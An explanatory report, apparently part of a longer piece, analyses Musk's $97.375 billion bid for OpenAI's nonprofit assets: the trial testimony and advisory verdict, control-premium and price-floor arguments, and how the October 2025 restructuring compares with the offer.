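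Musk's own legal team brought up the bid while questioning Birchall. One of the lawyers had passed the questioner a note, and when the judge asked who wrote it, Toberoff eventually said he had. He told her he had thought the question appropriate. She replied that it sounded as if he had wanted to "open the door", meaning to let the other side bring in evidence that had been off limits. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, traces the opening to Musk's earlier cross-examination, when his lawyers failed to object to a document.

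The next day, the judge called the testimony about the bid a "waste of time" and criticized Toberoff for being slow to admit his part in it (Atkins, 2026, *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty*). It is unclear whether she struck the testimony.

Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, testified on May 12 that the bid had surprised him. He said the lawsuit was supposed to be about the nonprofit's purpose, so an offer from for-profit investors to acquire the nonprofit "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). OpenAI's lawyers had made the same argument in February 2025.

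Taylor also testified that the board refused because its directors did not think one person should control the mission, according to Lopatto (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. That is more specific than the reason Savitt gave at the time. It is also a reason for turning down a real offer, since a sham bid would not have put anyone in control. Taylor had dealt with a Musk bid before, as chair of Twitter's board in 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of that company.

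OpenAI can argue without contradiction that the bid was a sham and that the board would have refused it anyway. But Taylor's testimony, as reported, added no evidence that the buyers were unable or unwilling to pay.

### Can a bid meant to raise the price be serious?

Birchall said the purpose was to make the attorney general consider a market price. A bid can have that purpose and still be serious, so he wasn't conceding OpenAI's case. Suppose a collector thinks a museum is about to sell a painting too cheaply to one of its own trustees, and bids $10 million to prevent it. If the museum accepts, the collector has to pay. The bid is serious even though the collector would have been content to see someone else pay $11 million, and it gives the museum information about what the painting is worth.

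Unlike a collector bidding at an auction, Musk's group did not have to pay, so it could name a high price without much risk of having to honor it. Its stated willingness to buy is therefore weaker evidence of a serious offer than an auction bid would be, and the missing financing matters more.

Still, to prove fraud, OpenAI has to show that Musk and xAI did not intend to buy the assets. A badly prepared bid doesn't prove that, and the Zuckerberg texts are evidence against it. It seems more likely that Musk would have been glad to own OpenAI at a price he liked, and saw that the bid would cause trouble for Altman even if it failed. The public evidence doesn't show which mattered more to him.

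### The verdict and the unresolved counterclaims

The jury did not have to decide whether the offer was serious. According to Local News Matters, the judge divided the trial into two phases. The first covered whether OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft were liable on Musk's claims, and the second covered what they would owe if they were. Neither phase included OpenAI's counterclaims.

On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for bringing his claims. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could have rejected it, but she accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust, and it had no bearing on whether the bid was a sham.

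Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. A party in federal court usually can't appeal until every claim in the case is resolved, so if OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, Musk might have needed the judge to enter a separate judgment on his own claims first. As of December 5, 2026, it is unclear whether he has appealed or whether OpenAI is still pursuing its counterclaims.

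## Did the bid change what the nonprofit received?

OpenAI announced on October 28, 2025 that it had finished restructuring. The nonprofit kept control of the new public benefit corporation and received 26% of its shares, worth about $130 billion, with a right to more if the company does extremely well. The shares alone were worth about a third more than the $97.375 billion Musk's consortium had offered in February.

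Most of that difference probably came from the company's growth, because press reports before Musk's bid had already put the nonprofit's share at about a quarter. The bid may have helped persuade OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in control, but pressure from two attorneys general explains that decision better.

### The price-floor argument

Until February 2025, the public had only rumors and rough estimates of the fair market value that OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to receive for its assets. That month, a group of outside investors offered $97.375 billion. If they would have paid it, the assets were worth at least that much to them. If the directors then gave up the same assets for $37.5 billion in shares of a company run by one of those directors, the attorneys general could ask why the charity had accepted about $60 billion less.

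Business Standard (2025) reported that Musk might have "raised the floor" on what the nonprofit would receive. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* made the same argument. Steve Jang, an investor, told Fortune (2025) that Musk probably didn't expect the board to accept, but that the bid forced a review and a vote and showed the market what the buyers thought OpenAI was worth. A refusal doesn't remove the floor, so a bid could be useful to Musk even if he expected to lose.

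The argument depends on the buyers being willing to pay, which is doubtful because their letter was not binding and there was no evidence of financing. An adviser could still have given the figure some weight, as a sign that several wealthy investors did not find it absurd, but could not safely have treated it as a minimum.

The lead buyer, xAI, was also OpenAI's competitor, so its bid may have exceeded fair market value, which usually means the price an ordinary investor would pay. Suppose an ordinary investor would pay $80 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and xAI expects to earn an extra $20 billion if it no longer has to compete with OpenAI. xAI could then offer $97 billion and come out ahead. A competitor can also gain by offering a high price it never intends to pay, if this makes its rival's restructuring more expensive.

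OpenAI also objected that control was not for sale. That objection was weak in February but became much stronger in May, when OpenAI changed its plan and left the nonprofit in control.

### How large was the offer?

Reporters often compared the offer with OpenAI's total valuation, which kept changing.

| Value of the whole company | The offer as a share of it | Value of a 25% stake |
|---|---|---|
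| $157 billion (October 2024 funding round) | 62% | $39 billion |
| $260 billion (SoftBank talks, before new money) | 37% | $65 billion |
| $300 billion (SoftBank talks, upper figure) | 32% | $75 billion |
| $500 billion (implied by the October 2025 terms) | 19% | $125 billion |

The consortium was bidding only for the nonprofit's interest, so these percentages do not show whether it bid high or low. If the nonprofit's claim on profits was worth a quarter of a $300 billion company, the offer was 30% above the claim's value, but if the claim was worth half, the offer was 35% below.

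To match Musk's $97.4 billion offer, the nonprofit would have needed 62% of OpenAI's shares at a valuation of $157 billion, or 32% at $300 billion. No press report suggested that OpenAI was considering a stake as large as 62%. Siegler, a technology writer, noticed that a smaller stake could also match the offer if OpenAI's valuation rose. With 25% of the shares, the nonprofit would match it once the company was worth about $390 billion.

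Siegler also estimated how much of the offer was for control. He guessed that the nonprofit would get 25% of a $300 billion company, or $75 billion, which left a premium of $22.4 billion. He called that number made up, but it is about 30% of the $75 billion, within the usual range for a control premium. Nobody on the buyers' side has publicly explained how they chose the price, so the match may be a coincidence.

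Obsolete put the usual premium for control at 20% to 30% of a company's value, and occasionally 70%, so control of a $300 billion OpenAI might be worth $60 billion to $210 billion. This is far higher than Siegler's figure because Obsolete applied the percentage to the whole company, while Siegler applied it only to the nonprofit's stake.

In an ordinary takeover, it makes little difference which base the control premium is calculated on, because the buyer purchases nearly all the shares and pays the premium on each. OpenAI's nonprofit had full control but perhaps only a minority of the expected profits. A buyer would run the entire company, which is a reason to calculate the premium on the whole company's value. But the buyer could not keep the profits owed to Microsoft and the others, so control would be worth less to them than to someone who owned everything.

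If Obsolete is right that the nonprofit's stake was worth $75 billion, the consortium's $97.4 billion bid was low. Adding even the smallest premium, $60 billion, brings the total to $135 billion. The floor set by the bid would then have given the nonprofit little protection.

### Special voting rights and the decision to keep control

On February 18, four days after the board rejected the bid, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board. According to Reuters' *OpenAI weighs special voting rights to guard against hostile takeovers, FT reports* (2025), Altman and the directors were looking at ways to preserve the board's power after the restructuring but had not made a firm decision. Nolan (2025) added in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* that the change would also help OpenAI answer its critics.

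If each share in the PBC carried one vote, a nonprofit with 25% of the shares could lose control to anyone who bought 51% from the investors and employees. Special voting rights would let the nonprofit choose the directors however few shares it held. The board could refuse Musk's February offer without such rights because he was trying to buy the nonprofit's own assets, but the nonprofit would need those rights after the restructuring, when a buyer could buy shares from the other shareholders.

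On May 5, 2025, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in their letter to California's attorney general ten days later that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and could veto a sale of the company. They attributed the decision to the board's deliberation and to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice also credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Jennings had opened her review on October 9, 2024, four months before the bid.

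OpenAI would have little reason to credit Musk, whatever had happened in private. The bid may have made giving up control look too expensive, because critics could point to $97.375 billion and ask for at least that much if the nonprofit sold control. The nonprofit would not be owed a premium if it kept control.

In April, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations cited Musk's bid in a petition asking Bonta to obtain a proper valuation of the charity's assets and distribute them to independent charities. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the bid "would have no relevance" even if it had been genuine, because control would not change.

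The nonprofit was still going to exchange its claim on OpenAI's profits for shares, and Musk's consortium had offered to buy that claim along with control. But the consortium named one price for everything, so nobody could tell how much of it was for the claim on profits.

Musk's lawyer, Toberoff, said the new plan "changes nothing", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI ditches plan to convert to for-profit business* (2025). He also complained, in BusinessWorld's *OpenAI dials back conversion plan, nonprofit to retain control*, that the nonprofit would receive a "sharply reduced ownership stake" when it "currently holds majority equity".

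The word "majority" is questionable. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, says the nonprofit previously held only about 2% of the equity, based on 2023 reporting, plus a right to all profits above the investors' caps, which is hard to value.

The campaign also pointed out that OpenAI had not explained what "control" meant and had promised only that the nonprofit would be a "large shareholder". OpenAI first published a figure on September 11, when Taylor (2025) wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the stake would exceed $100 billion.

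The $100 billion figure is slightly more than Musk's offer, and the board may have wanted it to be. But it is also a round number, and the stake was valued $30 billion higher the next month. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both offices to reject the plan anyway, arguing that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023.

### The terms of October 2025

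According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the PBC's shares, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold 47%. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion.

The foundation also holds a warrant, a contract that lets it acquire more shares at a set price. The warrant pays off if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. The foundation receives more shares the further the price rises above that level. OpenAI calls the potential addition "significant" but has not given a formula.

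The nonprofit gave up its right to all profit above the investors' caps. In the earlier example, an investor takes the first $10 billion of profit and the nonprofit gets the rest. If the company earned $10 billion, the nonprofit would get $2.6 billion from a 26% shareholding instead of nothing. If the company earned $100 billion, it would get $26 billion instead of $90 billion.

Not counting the warrant, the charity gains on average from switching to shares only if the chance of the larger outcome is below about 4%. OpenAI's real numbers are different and mostly secret.

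In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz thinks the nonprofit lost badly. He argues that it already held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his view that a fair deal would have left it with more than half the shares, which would be worth more than $250 billion at a $500 billion valuation. If he is right, Musk's $97.4 billion bid was also far too low, and a board that used it as a benchmark would have shortchanged the charity.

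The attorneys general obtained commitments on control. Under a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the nonprofit would hold Class N shares, the only shares that can appoint the PBC's directors. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell itself, change its mission or issue other shares that can vote for directors. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine the deal.

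A future bidder could buy every share held by Microsoft, employees and investors and still not be able to appoint a director. This resembles the takeover defense OpenAI was considering in February.

OpenAI also agreed that the PBC's directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. A committee of the nonprofit's board can block a model's release, and the committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board. The PBC must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its technology and staff without charge.

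Critics doubted that the nonprofit's formal control would mean much. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called it "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did remove Altman in November 2023, but it took him back after nearly all the employees objected. Every director of the foundation except the safety committee's chair also sat on the PBC's board initially, though one more was due to leave the PBC's board within a year.

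The two offices disclosed much less about the money. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser and said one of her aims was fair financial treatment of the nonprofit. Bonta agreed not to object based on information from OpenAI, including its representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit.

Neither Delaware's announcement nor California's memorandum mentions Musk's bid. This is only weak evidence that the regulators ignored it, because the documents don't include any other benchmark or valuation of the stake either. Moelis could have given the $97.375 billion figure some weight or dismissed it.

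### Did the nonprofit get a larger share because of the bid?

The $37.5 billion stake reported in late 2024 was 24% of the company, and the nonprofit ended up with 26%. If it had received 24% of the $500 billion company, its shares would have been worth about $119 billion. On these figures, growth in the company's value accounts for about $82 billion of the increase from $37.5 billion to $130 billion, and the higher percentage for less than $11 billion.

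The nonprofit did a little better than this suggests, because new share sales would have diluted a stake it took earlier. If it had received 24% in October 2024, selling SoftBank $40 billion of new shares at a total valuation of $300 billion would have reduced that to about 21%. Something may therefore have raised its stake by a few percentage points. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, says OpenAI made several changes after talking to the attorneys general, but does not say whether a larger stake was one of them.

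Not For Private Gain gives a lower estimate of the nonprofit's stake under an earlier proposal, 9% to 19%, based on a rumored $30 billion. At a valuation of $300 billion, $30 billion is 10%, and 10% of the company at its October 2025 valuation would be $50 billion. Better terms would then account for $80 billion of the nonprofit's $130 billion, so the bid could have had a much larger effect.

The quarter share is better supported, because a source told Bloomberg 25% in the week of the bid, which fits the earlier reports. That source may have wanted the plan to look generous once Musk had named a price, but the sources for the earlier reports spoke before the bid and can't have had that motive. However, all these figures come from anonymous sources, and OpenAI never published an offer to compare with the final terms.

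A larger stake for the nonprofit would also have required someone else to give up shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) describes "painful negotiations" with Microsoft, whose final stake was one percentage point larger than the nonprofit's. A public offer of $97.375 billion might have helped the nonprofit's side argue against a smaller stake, but no public evidence shows that anyone used it that way.

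### Was the stake better than the offer?

Comparing the consortium's February price with the value of the shares in October is unfair to the consortium. At the $300 billion valuation under discussion when Musk bid, 26% of OpenAI would have been worth $78 billion, about $19 billion less than the offer. But the nonprofit also kept control, and a control premium of 20% to 30% would add $16 billion to $23 billion. At February prices, the nonprofit's stake and control were therefore worth roughly as much as the offer, leaving out the warrant and assuming the buyers would have paid in full.

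By October the shares were clearly worth more on paper than the cash would have been. If the nonprofit had taken the cash in February and earned 10% a year on it, it would have had about $104 billion, against $130 billion in shares. But the shares are harder to spend than cash, because a large holding in a private company is hard to sell quickly and a buyer might demand a discount. A 25% discount would reduce their value to almost exactly what the consortium offered. The nonprofit also has nearly all its wealth in one company, whose value could fall.

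In December 2026 the New York Times reported a much larger figure, $167 billion, from the foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the report at length, dates this value to December 31, 2025. It consists of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, presumably the warrant.

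Neither Slashdot's account nor EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the share price behind these figures. If the foundation still held 26% of OpenAI, its $140.2 billion in shares implies a value of about $539 billion for the whole company. The shares alone were worth 44% more than Musk's offer. Including a warrant brings the total to $167 billion, 72% more than the offer, but the warrant will be worth nothing unless the share price rises more than tenfold.

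The Times considered it almost certain that the stake had gained value during 2026, as OpenAI's valuation kept rising. The foundation has announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI risks. It gave away about $41 million in 2025. To spend $25 billion, it will probably have to sell some of its shares or borrow against them.
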